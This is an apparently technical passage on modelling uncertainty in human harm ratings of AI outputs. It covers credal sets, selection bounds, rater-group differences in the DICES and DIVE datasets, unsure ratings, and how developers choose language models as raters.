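If every vote has some chance, however small, of misreporting the rater's considered judgement, and we want to predict that judgement, the model's interval stays at [0, 1] no matter how many votes we collect. This follows from a result about imperfect observations in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005). The interval doesn't narrow because the set includes priors with *t* as close to 1 as we like. Someone with such a prior is practically certain that everybody finds the output unsafe, and explains every "safe" vote as a slip.

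In one of their examples, with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, the prediction jumps to 1 only for values of *t* above 0.99999. Leaving out the most extreme priors would solve the problem, and Cattaneo mentions a slightly smaller range for *t* as a reasonable choice. But the model would then no longer start from complete ignorance, and the choice of range would be open to dispute. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) extends the result to other quantities that we can't observe directly, and treats it as strong evidence against starting from near-ignorance in real problems.

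A developer can avoid the difficulty by defining θ in terms of the labels people would actually give, including slips. If θ should instead reflect their considered judgement, relative likelihood handles slips better. With a known 5% chance of a slip in either direction, B's interval widens only from [0.50, 0.69] to [0.50, 0.71].

### People who never rate

All these intervals assume random sampling, but paid raters are not a random sample of the public. They have signed up with a platform, accepted its pay and agreed to read unpleasant material. The people most upset by such material may be the least likely to take the job or stay in it. If so, hiring more raters in the same way narrows the intervals but does not remove the bias.

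The economist Charles Manski developed a way to bound this kind of error without assuming anything about the missing people. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply it to election polls. They divide the population into people who would answer if asked and people who would not. For harm ratings, the unsafe share is then

θ = (share among the reachable) × (fraction reachable) + (share among the unreachable) × (fraction unreachable).

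Votes can be used to estimate the share of reachable people who would say "unsafe", but the share among unreachable people could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose that 80% of the population is reachable and 60% of those people would say "unsafe". If all the unreachable people would say "safe", θ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If they would all say "unsafe", θ is 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. The width of this interval, 0.20, equals the unreachable fraction, so a larger sample does not narrow it.

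The table compares this width with the two kinds of sampling interval when 60% of raters say "unsafe":

| Raters | Imprecise Dirichlet, *s* = 2 | Relative likelihood, α = 0.15 | Selection, 20% unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Beyond about a hundred raters, selection adds more uncertainty than sampling does. One interval can include both sources of uncertainty. If B's hundred raters came from the reachable 80%, its interval from relative likelihood grows from [0.50, 0.69] to [0.40, 0.75]. Dominitz and Manski also give a formula for the largest typical error when a pollster reports the midpoint of the estimated bound. With 80% reachable, this error falls only from 0.108 to 0.100 as the number of respondents rises from a hundred to ten thousand.

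The width due to selection doesn't depend on how much raters disagree, so in that respect it reflects only epistemic uncertainty. It can also be reduced, but only by reaching the people missing from the sample.

The bound soon becomes too wide to be useful as the response rate falls. Dominitz and Manski discuss a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, for which pollsters called more than 113,000 voters to get 1,532 respondents. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 percentage points, but with a response rate of about 1.4%, the bound on a candidate's share runs from under 1% to over 99%. The workers on a rating platform are also a tiny fraction of any country's adults, so the bound for them would be nearly vacuous. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician William Cochran tried the idea for surveys with missing data in 1953 and abandoned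 it because the results were often so conservative.

Dominitz and Manski propose adding assumptions about the missing people and stating them openly. If the developer can defend the claim that the unsafe share among the unreachable is within 20 percentage points of the 60% among the reachable, the interval shrinks from [0.48, 0.68] to [0.56, 0.64]. The usual practice of reweighting requires a much stronger assumption, that within each demographic group the people who answer are like those who do not. Reweighting DICES-350 could correct for its many Generation Z raters, but not for differences between young people who rate chatbots for money and young people who would never do so.

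Quality checks can also make the remaining raters unrepresentative. The DICES-350 team removed 19 of its 123 raters, about 15%. Suppose the votes of those 19 are no evidence of what they really thought. Then, for a conversation that 60% of the remaining raters called unsafe, the share of the original 123 who thought it unsafe could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.66. This interval is much wider than the 0.02 that the imprecise Dirichlet model gives for 104 votes. It is probably too wide here, because there is little reason to think that careless raters have unusual views about harm. But fast or uniform answers can also come from people with firm and simple views, and discarding them would then bias the share.

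### Raters who judge many outputs

When the same people rate every output, the errors in the estimates are shared across outputs, even if the panel was chosen at random. Each output's interval is still valid on its own. But if the panel happens to be strict, its estimates of θ will tend to be too high for all the outputs, and averaging over more outputs will not correct this.

Suppose the share of conversations a rater calls "unsafe" has a standard deviation of 0.15 across raters. If the same five people rate 350 conversations, differences in strictness alone give the average unsafe share a standard error of 0.067, and having them rate 3,500 conversations would not reduce it. If a new group of five people rated each of the 350 conversations, the standard error would be 0.004.

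*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2026) relies on a similar independence assumption when it uses sets of priors to estimate how often a language model fails. The paper justifies the assumption by limiting the method to tasks that each start in a new chat session, with no memory of earlier ones. The assumption is harder to defend for human raters, who bring the same habits and views to every output.

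Pandita and colleagues measured how much shared raters matter when developers compare models. They resampled real ratings to simulate two models, one that answered as another draw of human raters would and a copy with 30% of its answers changed at random. A good test should find the copy worse. They ran the simulation once with the same raters judging every item and once with a fresh draw of raters for each item, which earlier work had in effect assumed.

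On DICES-350, with 5,000 ratings in total and majority labels as the standard, the fresh draws gave a p-value of 0.019. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.) Keeping the raters the same raised it to 0.045, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The effect was greater for a set of social media comments rated in batches of twenty, where accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

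Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item. When they compared the shares of each label instead of the majority labels, the best number of raters per conversation on DICES-350 rose from 40 with fresh draws to 100 with shared raters. Comparing shares also made it possible to detect a difference with fewer ratings. With only 20% of the copy's answers changed and shared raters, a test based on the average error in the shares found a significant difference with 2,500 ratings. A test based on accuracy against the majority labels found none with any number of ratings up to 50,000. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), an earlier study by members of the same group, reached a similar result. In six of its seven datasets, the design that detected a difference in mean absolute error with the fewest total ratings used 50 or 100 ratings per item.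 In the seventh, one rating per item was enough.

These numbers apply to comparing models across a whole test set, not to choosing how many raters a single output needs. They also depend on who was in the original pool. On the social media comments, nine to twenty raters per comment seemed enough when the researchers compared shares, but this may be because the data had so few raters per comment to begin with. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES-350 down to five raters and repeated the analysis, its p-values behaved much like those for the comments. Drawing a hundred votes from five people adds no information about what anyone else thinks.

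## Credal sets spanned by differing raters or groups

The imprecise Dirichlet model and relative likelihood both pool the votes and ignore who cast them. Another way to build a credal set is to take one distribution over the labels from each rater, or each group of raters, and form the convex hull of these distributions, the smallest convex set that contains them all. With two labels, the hull is the interval from the lowest probability of "unsafe" to the highest. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) builds sets of this kind for crowdsourcing and for medical imaging, where several experts label the same scans.

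### One dissenter is enough

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which the rater must pick exactly one label. A rater who picks "unsafe" contributes the distribution θ = 1, and one who picks "safe" contributes θ = 0. If even one rater disagrees with the rest, the hull is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which is the vacuous set. An output with 99 votes against 1 therefore gets the same set as an output with 50 against 50. Outputs A and B also get [0, 1], while C gets the single point 1 from five votes, all "unsafe".

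More ratings make this worse, because the hull can only grow as the developer adds raters, whereas a measure of ignorance should shrink. Suppose that 1% of the population would call some output unsafe. Five random raters have about a 5% chance of including at least one of these people, and 104 raters, the number in DICES-350, have about a 65% chance.

Raters' votes are not estimates of θ. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a credal set to a committee whose members all have opinions about the same unknown quantity, but a rater who finds an output unsafe has no particular opinion about how many other people do. The convex hull of the votes is no better if each output has one correct label, because it ignores how many votes each label received.

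Venkatesh and colleagues measure the size of the set over a whole dataset, which avoids the collapse. They prove that if every rater has a fixed answer for each output, the size equals the disagreement rate of the two raters who disagree most often. If that pair differs on 30% of outputs, the size is 0.3. With ten raters, developers need only about 375 outputs to estimate the size to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

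A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make the two raters agree. Venkatesh and colleagues call this term an "irreducible constant" because more data from the same raters cannot lower it. This is hard to reconcile with the standard reading of credal sets, in which a set's size represents epistemic uncertainty. Their argument for why the disagreement is a problem would also hold even if we knew both raters' views perfectly. If two raters differ on 30% of outputs, any way of labelling those outputs contradicts at least one of the raters on at least 15% of all outputs.

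Disagreement rates can also overstate the size of a credal set because they count random labeling errors as differences between raters. Two raters who each mislabel a random 20% of outputs have the same label distribution for every output, so the hull is a single point, yet they will give different answers on 32% of outputs. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that when labels are partly random, the observed rate is only an upper limit.

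The disagreement rate also depends on which outputs people rate. Suppose two raters disagree about half of all edgy jokes and nothing else. Their disagreement rate is 1% if such jokes make up 2% of the outputs, and 20% if they make up 40%. Venkatesh and colleagues call this a gating effect, and warn that a modest change in the inputs can expose a lot of hidden disagreement.

### Groups and their weights

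A group of raters can split, so its share of "unsafe" votes need not be 0 or 1. Suppose one group calls an output unsafe 30% of the time and another 70% of the time. The hull is [0.3, 0.7], which looks more sensible than the vacuous set. If *w* is the second group's fraction of the reference population, the population's unsafe share is

θ = 0.3(1 − *w*) + 0.7*w* = 0.3 + 0.4*w*.

If the two groups are equally large, θ is exactly 0.5. Someone who knows both shares and the group sizes has no epistemic uncertainty about the label distribution, yet the hull still has a width of 0.4, because the width here reflects only the difference between the groups.

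It also depends on how we draw the groups. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from DICES-350 in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully encourages it. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters 36% said "unsafe", and among the 23 Black raters 70% did. The paper suggests that the history of racial violence against Black Americans may explain the gap. Age and gender made less difference. The same 104 votes therefore produce very different hulls:

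| Grouping | Lowest and highest share of "unsafe" | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.59 | 0 |
| Women and men | 0.55 to 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Three age groups | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Black and White raters only | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Each rater separately | 0 to 1 | 1 |

Nobody's knowledge of the conversation or of the raters' votes changes from one row to the next.

### When the mix of groups is unknown

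The hull can be the right set when the mix is unknown, as in the earlier example of a chatbot released in one of two countries. Suppose we know the two group shares, but we know only that *w* lies somewhere between *w*₁ and *w*₂. Then θ lies between 0.3 + 0.4*w*₁ and 0.3 + 0.4*w*₂, so

width = (difference between the group shares) × (*w*₂ − *w*₁).

The interval for θ has zero width if the groups agree or if we know the mix. If the second group makes up between 40% and 60% of the population, θ is between 0.46 and 0.54. The interval is as wide as the hull only if *w* could be anything from 0 to 1. Venkatesh and colleagues justify their construction in the same way, by supposing that a fixed but unknown mixture of labellers produces the data. The hull is the set of all possible mixtures.

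When other companies build products on a developer's model, the developer may not know whether the users will mostly be teenagers in one country or retirees in another. If the reference population is the model's future users, this uncertainty about *w* is epistemic in the ordinary sense. Data on who uses the products will reduce it, whereas more ratings will only locate the ends of the interval more precisely.

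Even then, using the hull requires two assumptions. The groups must cover everyone in the reference population, since a third group with a share of 0.9 would put θ outside [0.3, 0.7] if it were large enough. The users from each group must also judge outputs as the raters from that group do. The hull will also often be too wide, because developers usually know something about their market. For a general-purpose chatbot in the United States, for example, they can reasonably rule out the possibility that all the users are White men.

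An unknown mix also links the outputs, because the same people use the chatbot throughout. Suppose the two groups' shares are 0.3 and 0.7 for one output and 0.7 and 0.3 for another. Each output has the hull [0.3, 0.7], but the two values of θ add up to 1 whatever *w* is, so their average is always 0.5. The set that Venkatesh and colleagues use preserves this link, because it contains mixtures of whole labellers. In Wang and Chau's framework, each item has its own set of label distributions, and these separate sets determine the range of the average. For the two hulls, that range would be 0.3 to 0.7.

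### Protecting minorities

Some people would use the hull even when the mix is known, because averaging can hide a minority's view. If a panel were 80% White and 20% Black and voted as the raters in the lynching example did, about 43% would say "unsafe" and the majority label would be "safe". The hull would still include the 70% "unsafe" rate among Black raters.

For training, Venkatesh and colleagues propose choosing the classifier that does best under the least favourable distribution in the credal set, so that it cannot score well by matching the majority alone. In their example, only some radiologists notice a rare but critical finding on a scan, and a majority vote would erase it.

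However, a plain list of the group distributions protects minorities just as well as their convex hull. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that the least favourable distribution is always one of the original labellers' distributions, never a mixture, so their method needs only the list. A list also shows which group objects, and it includes groups whose views are not extreme. With three groups at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the hull is the same without the middle group. Aroyo and colleagues present the DICES votes as such a list, with distributions for different demographic groups.

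The list also has the advantage that nobody will mistake it for a statement of ignorance. A developer who reads [0.36, 0.70] as uncertainty about the lynching conversation may pay for more ratings. These would probably confirm that Black and White raters judge the conversation differently, and the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's judgement.

Worst-case training can also backfire when the labellers are individuals. If one rater answers by tossing a coin, every classifier will disagree with that rater about half the time, so its worst-case error will be at least about 50%. Any classifier whose error is no higher than this for every other rater then counts as optimal. A single careless rater can therefore remove the protection the method was meant to give the minority.

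### How much groups differ

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tested for group differences in DICES-350. It measured how well members of a group agree with one another and, separately, with raters outside the group, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recomputed it.

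Agreement was low everywhere, ranging from 0.145 to 0.215 within the five racial and ethnic groups and from 0.159 to 0.189 between each group and the other raters. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own, but combinations of race and gender mattered more. White men agreed with one another about 1.26 times as well as they agreed with others, and this was the only such ratio that stayed significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. It was high mainly because white men preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women agreed with one another only about half as well as they agreed with other raters, so they did not share a point of view as a group in these data.

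Homan and colleagues combined the two DICES datasets, which gave them about 101,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters. They used a Bayesian multilevel model to separate the effects of several rater characteristics. The model assigns each rater and each conversation its own baseline, so that a very strict rater does not count as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence. Race alone had no clear effect for most groups once the model held the other characteristics constant. But South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe" than older ones.

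Some differences between groups depended on the conversation. The model's estimate of the chance that an Indigenous woman would say "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme. For White women, the estimates for the two kinds of conversation differed by only 11 percentage points. A developer therefore cannot measure the gap between two groups once and apply it to every output.

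*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest comparison for images and introduces the DIVE dataset. Its 637 raters, whose comments on distorted faces and fake blood came up earlier, belonged to 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each rater scored about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts on a five-point scale of harm. The team deliberately favoured images that had split trained safety raters, so disagreement in DIVE is probably higher than it would be for ordinary images.

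The average differences were small. When raters judged how harmful they found the image themselves, the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, the largest gap between ethnic groups. The probability that a Generation Z rater would give a higher score than a Generation X rater was 0.503. The gaps were smaller still when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

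Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that a panel from one group would usually flag and a panel of everyone else would usually pass. For each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups, they found 24 to 28 such images among the 450 that concerned bias, or about 5% to 6%.

Raters who agree about harm can still give different scores because they use the scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, point out that some raters use only the ends of a scale, while others cluster around the middle. Two groups could rank a set of images identically from mildest to worst and still have different unsafe shares, because one group starts saying "unsafe" at a lower level of harm. This difference belongs in θ if θ describes the labels people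 would give, but if θ is meant to describe how severe people find the harm, part of the hull's width comes from how they use the rating scale.

### The spread inside the groups

Most of the disagreement in these datasets is between members of the same group. This is true even of the lynching conversation, which Homan and colleagues chose to illustrate a racial difference. By the law of total variance, whether a rater is Black or White accounts for about 11% of the variance in those 48 raters' votes. The other 89% is disagreement within the two groups, which the hull of the two group shares leaves out.

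Adding demographics to the multilevel model also reduced the unexplained differences between raters only slightly. Homan and colleagues express the remaining spread between raters as an odds ratio, which would be 1 if all raters were equally strict. It was 2.33 in a model without demographic information and 2.25 in one that included race, gender, age, education and several of their combinations. The comparison is rough because 44 raters did not report their race and the second model may leave them out.

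By another of the paper's measures, demographics appear to matter more, since the characteristics in the model account for almost 30% of the variance. But these characteristics include the phase of data collection, which had some of the largest effects and partly reflects which conversations people rated. The total variance explained, including the separate baselines for raters and conversations, rose only from 59% to 60%.

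Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, found a similar pattern when they correlated each DICES-350 rater's labels with GPT-4's. Across all raters, these correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107. If race and gender explained much of the variation, the standard deviation should have been clearly lower within each group, but it ranged from 0.075 among Latinx women to 0.132 among Asian men. This evidence is indirect, since two raters can agree equally well with GPT-4 and still disagree with each other. Movva and colleagues also concluded that the dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4 agreed better with some groups than with others.

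Dividing raters into finer groups would capture more of the spread, but the groups soon become very small. In DICES-350, the ten combinations of race and gender contain between 4 and 16 raters each. Sampling error then moves the lowest share down and the highest share up. If every group had the same true share of 0.6, the correct hull would be a single point, but the lowest and highest observed shares would still differ by about 0.25 on average across the five racial groups and by about 0.5 across the ten race and gender groups. Putting each rater in a separate group would produce the vacuous set again.

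DIVE has this problem too, despite its size. Its 1,000 images have about 32,000 ratings, or roughly one rating per image from each of the 30 groups. That is enough to compare groups over many images. But for a single image, with the scores reduced to "safe" and "unsafe", one group's only rater can widen the hull to the full range from 0 to 1.

Statistical models do not make up for having few raters in a group. Homan and colleagues had only ten Indigenous raters. They estimated an odds ratio of 3.1 for the combined effect of being Indigenous and having no more than a high-school education, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.7.

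A better hull would include sampling error. For the lynching conversation, relative likelihood with a threshold of 0.15 gives the White raters' share a lower limit of 0.19 and the Black raters' share an upper limit of 0.86. If we did not know the mix of the two groups, θ could be anywhere in [0.19, 0.86]. If the reference population had the same mix as the 104 raters, pooling the votes would give about [0.49, 0.68]. The wider interval combines a real difference between the groups, ignorance of the mix and a shortage of raters, and we cannot tell from its width alone how much each contributes.

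Raters can also be grouped by how often they agree with one another instead of by demographics, as Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Majority Voting*. In one Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset, this divides eleven raters into three clusters. Belay and colleagues report that, across 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, classifiers trained on such clusters did better than those trained on majority votes or on each rater separately. Such clusters should capture more disagreement than race or age does, since they are based directly on how often raters agree.

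Clusters of raters are less useful for building a credal set. Belay and colleagues usually reduce each cluster to its majority label, and with two labels the hull of these majority labels is again either a single point or the whole interval. Keeping each cluster's share of votes for a label would avoid this. But if the raters are a random sample of the reference population, the cluster sizes also estimate its mix of clusters, and weighting each cluster's share by its size gives back the pooled share of the votes. The hull would be needed only for a population whose mix of clusters is unknown, and no census or market research measures that mix.

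## Ratings that are unsure or accept more than one label

Raters do not always settle on one label. The unsafe share for the lynching conversation is 0.59 if we count its eight unsure raters as not objecting, and 0.64 if we leave them out. Each calculation assumes something about what those eight people thought. We can avoid the assumption by treating each rater's answer as a set of labels, with "unsure" as the set that contains both.

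### From sets of labels to bounds

Suppose 40% of a population calls an output unsafe, 35% calls it safe and 25% is unsure. If all the unsure people would eventually say "safe", θ is 0.40, and if they would all say "unsafe", it is 0.65. Without knowing more about them, we can only place θ between 0.40 and 0.65.

The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the general version of this calculation in 1967. It uses a random set, which is a random draw whose result is a set instead of a single value. Here the set contains the labels that a randomly chosen rater leaves open. Let m(E) be the share of raters whose answer is the set E. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, give Dempster's bounds for any event A:

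- The lower probability of A is the sum of m(E) over all sets E that lie entirely inside A.
- The upper probability of A is the sum of m(E) over all sets E that have at least one label in common with A.

The lower probability of "unsafe" is 0.40, which counts only the "unsafe" answers. Adding the unsure answers, which are consistent with "unsafe", gives an upper probability of 0.65.

The method is more useful with three or more labels, because a rater can then rule out one label without choosing between the others. Suppose that a hundred raters judge how harmful an output is:

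| Labels left open | Raters |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 50 |
| Severe | 10 |
| Mild or severe | 20 |
| Harmless or mild | 10 |
| Any of the three | 10 |

The share of raters who would see some harm, mild or severe, is between 0.30 and 0.50. The twenty raters who answered "mild or severe" count towards the lower bound, even though they did not commit to either degree of harm. If the form had offered only the three labels and an "unsure" button, these twenty would have looked the same as raters with no idea, and the lower bound would have fallen to 0.10.

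Glenn Shafer later used the same sums without assuming a population. In his theory of evidence, the lower bound is a degree of belief and the upper bound is a degree of plausibility. A standard example is an unreliable witness. Suppose a toxicologist reports that a mixture is unsafe, and we give the report a 0.8 probability of being reliable and a 0.2 probability of being worthless. The belief in "unsafe" is then 0.8 and its plausibility is 1. The belief in "safe" is 0, because a worthless report supports neither label. Shafer's version suits an output with one correct label, while Dempster's is suited to describing a share of a population.

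Like Manski's bounds for people who never rate, Dempster's bounds for θ do not narrow when the developer recruits more raters of the same kind. Unlike people who never rate, though, unsure raters can be asked again. For the lynching conversation, the eight unsure raters widen the single value of 0.59 to the interval [0.59, 0.66]. Adding sampling error by relative likelihood, with the same threshold as before, widens the interval to [0.49, 0.75].

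### Two meanings of "unsure"

These bounds assume that every unsure rater would settle on one label with more thought. But some may have already thought it through and found both labels acceptable. A rater who knows that "Cheesehead" can be friendly or a slur could reasonably say that "Yes" and "No" are both correct when asked whether the sentence is derogatory.

Couso and Dubois distinguish two kinds of set that can be written the same way. An epistemic set lists the candidates for a single true value. For example, if we know only roughly when a president was born, we can give a range of dates and narrow it as we learn more. An ontic set is itself the thing we want to describe, such as the set of languages a person speaks. If someone speaks English and French, both are correct, and they are not competing candidates for one true language.

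If the 25% who are unsure accept both labels, their answers are ontic sets and nothing is missing. The share of people who accept "unsafe" is exactly 0.65, and the share who accept only "unsafe" is exactly 0.40. These are two different quantities, and the credal set over the three possible answers (only "safe", only "unsafe", or both) contains a single distribution. An analyst who assumed the epistemic reading would instead treat 0.40 and 0.65 as bounds on one unknown share and report an interval 0.25 wide.

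The choice of reading also affects later calculations. Couso and Dubois warn that conditional probability, variance and regression can all go wrong if we confuse the two readings. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of the raters in the table who see some harm call it "severe". On the ontic reading, thirty raters reject "harmless", and exactly a third of them accept only "severe". On the epistemic reading, some raters who left "harmless" open might also end up seeing harm, and the share of "severe" among all who see harm could be anything from 0.2 to 1.

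The two readings sometimes lead to the same results. Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, describes an analysis of stochastic dominance in interval-valued data where they agree exactly. One distribution stochastically dominates another if it is shifted towards higher values across its whole range.

Election researchers have the same problem with undecided voters. *Consideration Set Sampling to Analyze Undecided Respondents* (2023) uses a German pre-election poll to show that pollsters can easily ask people for all the options they are still considering. Kreiss explains in a dissertation that these answers can be read ontically, as the voter's position at the time of the poll, or epistemically, as a set that contains the voter's eventual, still unknown vote. *Towards Improving Electoral Forecasting by Including Undecided Voters and Interval-valued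 Prior Knowledge* (Kreiss, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2021) uses the epistemic reading for forecasting. Plass, Fink and colleagues used data from the 2013 German election to model undecided voters' positions as ontic sets, then reread the same answers as epistemic sets to produce interval forecasts.

The epistemic reading works for elections because an undecided voter who goes to the polls will have to choose. Harm rating involves no such later choice, so a rater who accepts both labels will pick one only if the form requires it.

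How to interpret an "unsure" rating therefore depends on what the developer wants to measure. If θ is the share of people who would pick "unsafe" when forced to choose, then even someone who accepts both labels leaves part of θ unknown, and the developer can find out which label they would pick by removing the "unsure" button. If the developer wants to know which labels people find acceptable, that person has already answered in full, and removing the button discards the answer.

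### What forced choice hides

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how this loss affects evaluations. They compare forced choice with a format in which each rater selects every label that seems reasonable. They call the selected labels a response set. With two labels, there are three possible response sets: only "unsafe", only "safe", and both.

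The researchers explain their model in more detail in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). A matrix, F, gives the probability that a rater with a certain response set will pick each label when forced to choose:

| | Accepts only "unsafe" | Accepts only "safe" | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "unsafe" | 1 | 0 | *f* |
| Picks "safe" | 0 | 1 | 1 − *f* |

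People who accept only one label pick it. Those who accept both pick "unsafe" with probability *f*, which may depend on their habits or on the order of the buttons. The unsafe share under forced choice is therefore

θ = (share who accept only "unsafe") + *f* × (share who accept both).

A second matrix, E, gives the probability that a rater who would select one response set after careful thought actually selects another, for example by overlooking a possible interpretation. To predict the forced choices, we start with the share of raters who would select each response set after careful thought, multiply by E to allow for errors, and then multiply by F.

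In their main theorem, Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can recover the response sets from the forced choices only if the task is fully specified, which means that there are no more possible response sets than labels on the form. This limit holds even if raters make no errors. With two labels, the forced choices provide one independent number, θ, while the response sets have two independent shares, so many combinations of shares lead to the same θ.

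Two invented populations illustrate the theorem. In the first, half the people accept only "unsafe" and half accept only "safe". In the second, 30% accept only "unsafe", 30% accept only "safe", and 40% accept both but split evenly when forced to choose. Forced choices are therefore 50–50 in both populations, but 50% of people accept "unsafe" in the first and 70% in the second. A developer who blocks any output that at least 60% of people accept as "unsafe" should block an output rated this way in the second population but not in the first.

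Forced choices from more raters cannot distinguish the two populations, just as more data of the same kind do not help in Young's example of the hidden bit. In both populations, they narrow the credal set for θ around 0.5, but the share who accept "unsafe" could still be anything from 0.5 to 1. This uncertainty is epistemic because asking raters a different question would remove it.

Asking the same people twice might help tell the two populations apart. In the first population, nobody changes their answer. In the second, about 20% of all raters will change theirs if those who accept both labels choose afresh each time. However, if raters in the first population slip 11% of the time, they would change their answers about as often. And raters who accept both labels will never change their answers if they always break the tie the same way.

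The wording of the instructions also matters more for the second population. Its θ rises to 0.7 if raters must choose "unsafe" whenever that label seems reasonable, and falls to 0.3 if they may choose it only when "safe" would be unreasonable. The first population's share stays at 0.5 either way. Two groups of raters may therefore differ in θ because they break ties differently, even if they agree about which labels are reasonable.

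### Choosing a language model as the rater

This problem affects how developers choose language models to use as raters. They usually test candidate models on outputs that people have already rated and choose the one that agrees best with the human labels. If a model and a person accept the same labels for an output but pick different ones, the test counts this as a disagreement. A model can also pick the same label as a person while accepting a different set of labels.

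In the final version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on eleven rating tasks. Choosing a model by its agreement with forced choices could lead to one that performed up to 31% worse than the model chosen by comparing response sets. The earlier version measured performance at deciding which outputs to block and at estimating how common a property is. Toxicity was one of the properties, but many of the tasks concerned others, such as the fluency or factual consistency of a summary.

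The researchers had each model rate every item ten times in both formats to measure how it resolved ties. They describe this with β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative label also finds the positive one reasonable. The positive label, such as "fluent" or "unsafe", means the item has the property being rated. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models. In that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one standard measure of agreement, but using GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

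The evidence about human raters is weaker because the existing datasets contained only forced choices, not the raters' response sets. The researchers constructed those sets by assuming different values of β within the range they had measured for the models. The results therefore show how badly the usual test can fail if people resolve ties in certain ways, but not how often people do so. The models are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current ones, though the theorem does not depend on which model does the rating.

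Among tests that used forced choices, those based on majority labels selected poor models even when the assumed human β was small. A test that compared the shares of all the labels did almost as well as comparing response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

Guerdan and colleagues also propose a cheaper way to recover the missing information. Developers can keep their forced-choice data and collect both kinds of answer for a small subset. In the experiments, a hundred paired ratings were enough to choose models almost as well as with complete information. For harm ratings, the paired answers give an estimate of β, and then

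share who accept "unsafe" = θ + β(1 − θ).

For the two invented populations, β is 0 and 0.4, which gives the correct shares of 0.5 and 0.7.

But the experiments assumed that β is the same for every item within a task, and it probably varies between real outputs. If the two populations were the responses to two outputs in one dataset, the average β would be 0.2. The formula would then give 0.6 for both outputs, which is too high for one and too low for the other. This kind of correction may be good enough for comparing models over a whole dataset, but it can't show whether people disagree about a particular output or many of them accept both labels.

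### Raters' confidence and reliability

Another approach is to ask raters how sure they are. The subjective logic encodings of Vasilakes and colleagues represent each rating as a belief in each label plus an amount of uncertainty, which add up to 1. Each encoding is a random set that gives weight only to single labels and to the set of all labels.

The method then converts the opinion into imaginary votes, which it adds to a uniform prior. With two labels, the number of votes for a label is twice the belief divided by the uncertainty. A rater who says "unsafe" with an uncertainty of 0.2 has a belief of 0.8 and contributes eight votes. If we rate this person's reliability at 0.75, the belief falls to 0.6, the uncertainty rises to 0.4 and three votes remain. The method combines raters by adding up their votes.

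The method would count output A's five raters as forty votes if each had an uncertainty of 0.2 and perfect reliability, but a person's confidence in their own verdict is weak evidence of how many others share it. If a dataset has no information on confidence or reliability, the method sets the uncertainty to zero and returns an ordinary soft label, which is the same for outputs A and B.

Vasilakes and colleagues set out to model aleatoric uncertainty, but the uncertainty in the combined opinion approaches zero as more raters contribute, as epistemic uncertainty does. Only the balance between the labels remains, and it corresponds to disagreement.

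The encoding can represent both meanings of "unsure". A rater who has no verdict yet puts all the weight on uncertainty and contributes no votes. A rater who is sure that both labels are acceptable could divide the belief equally between them, with little uncertainty. A single question about confidence would not distinguish these two raters, since both might answer "50%". Even if the form distinguishes them, combining the ratings loses part of the difference. If all raters have the same uncertainty and reliability, the two invented populations produce equal numbers of votes for "safe" and "unsafe", and their combined opinions are identical.

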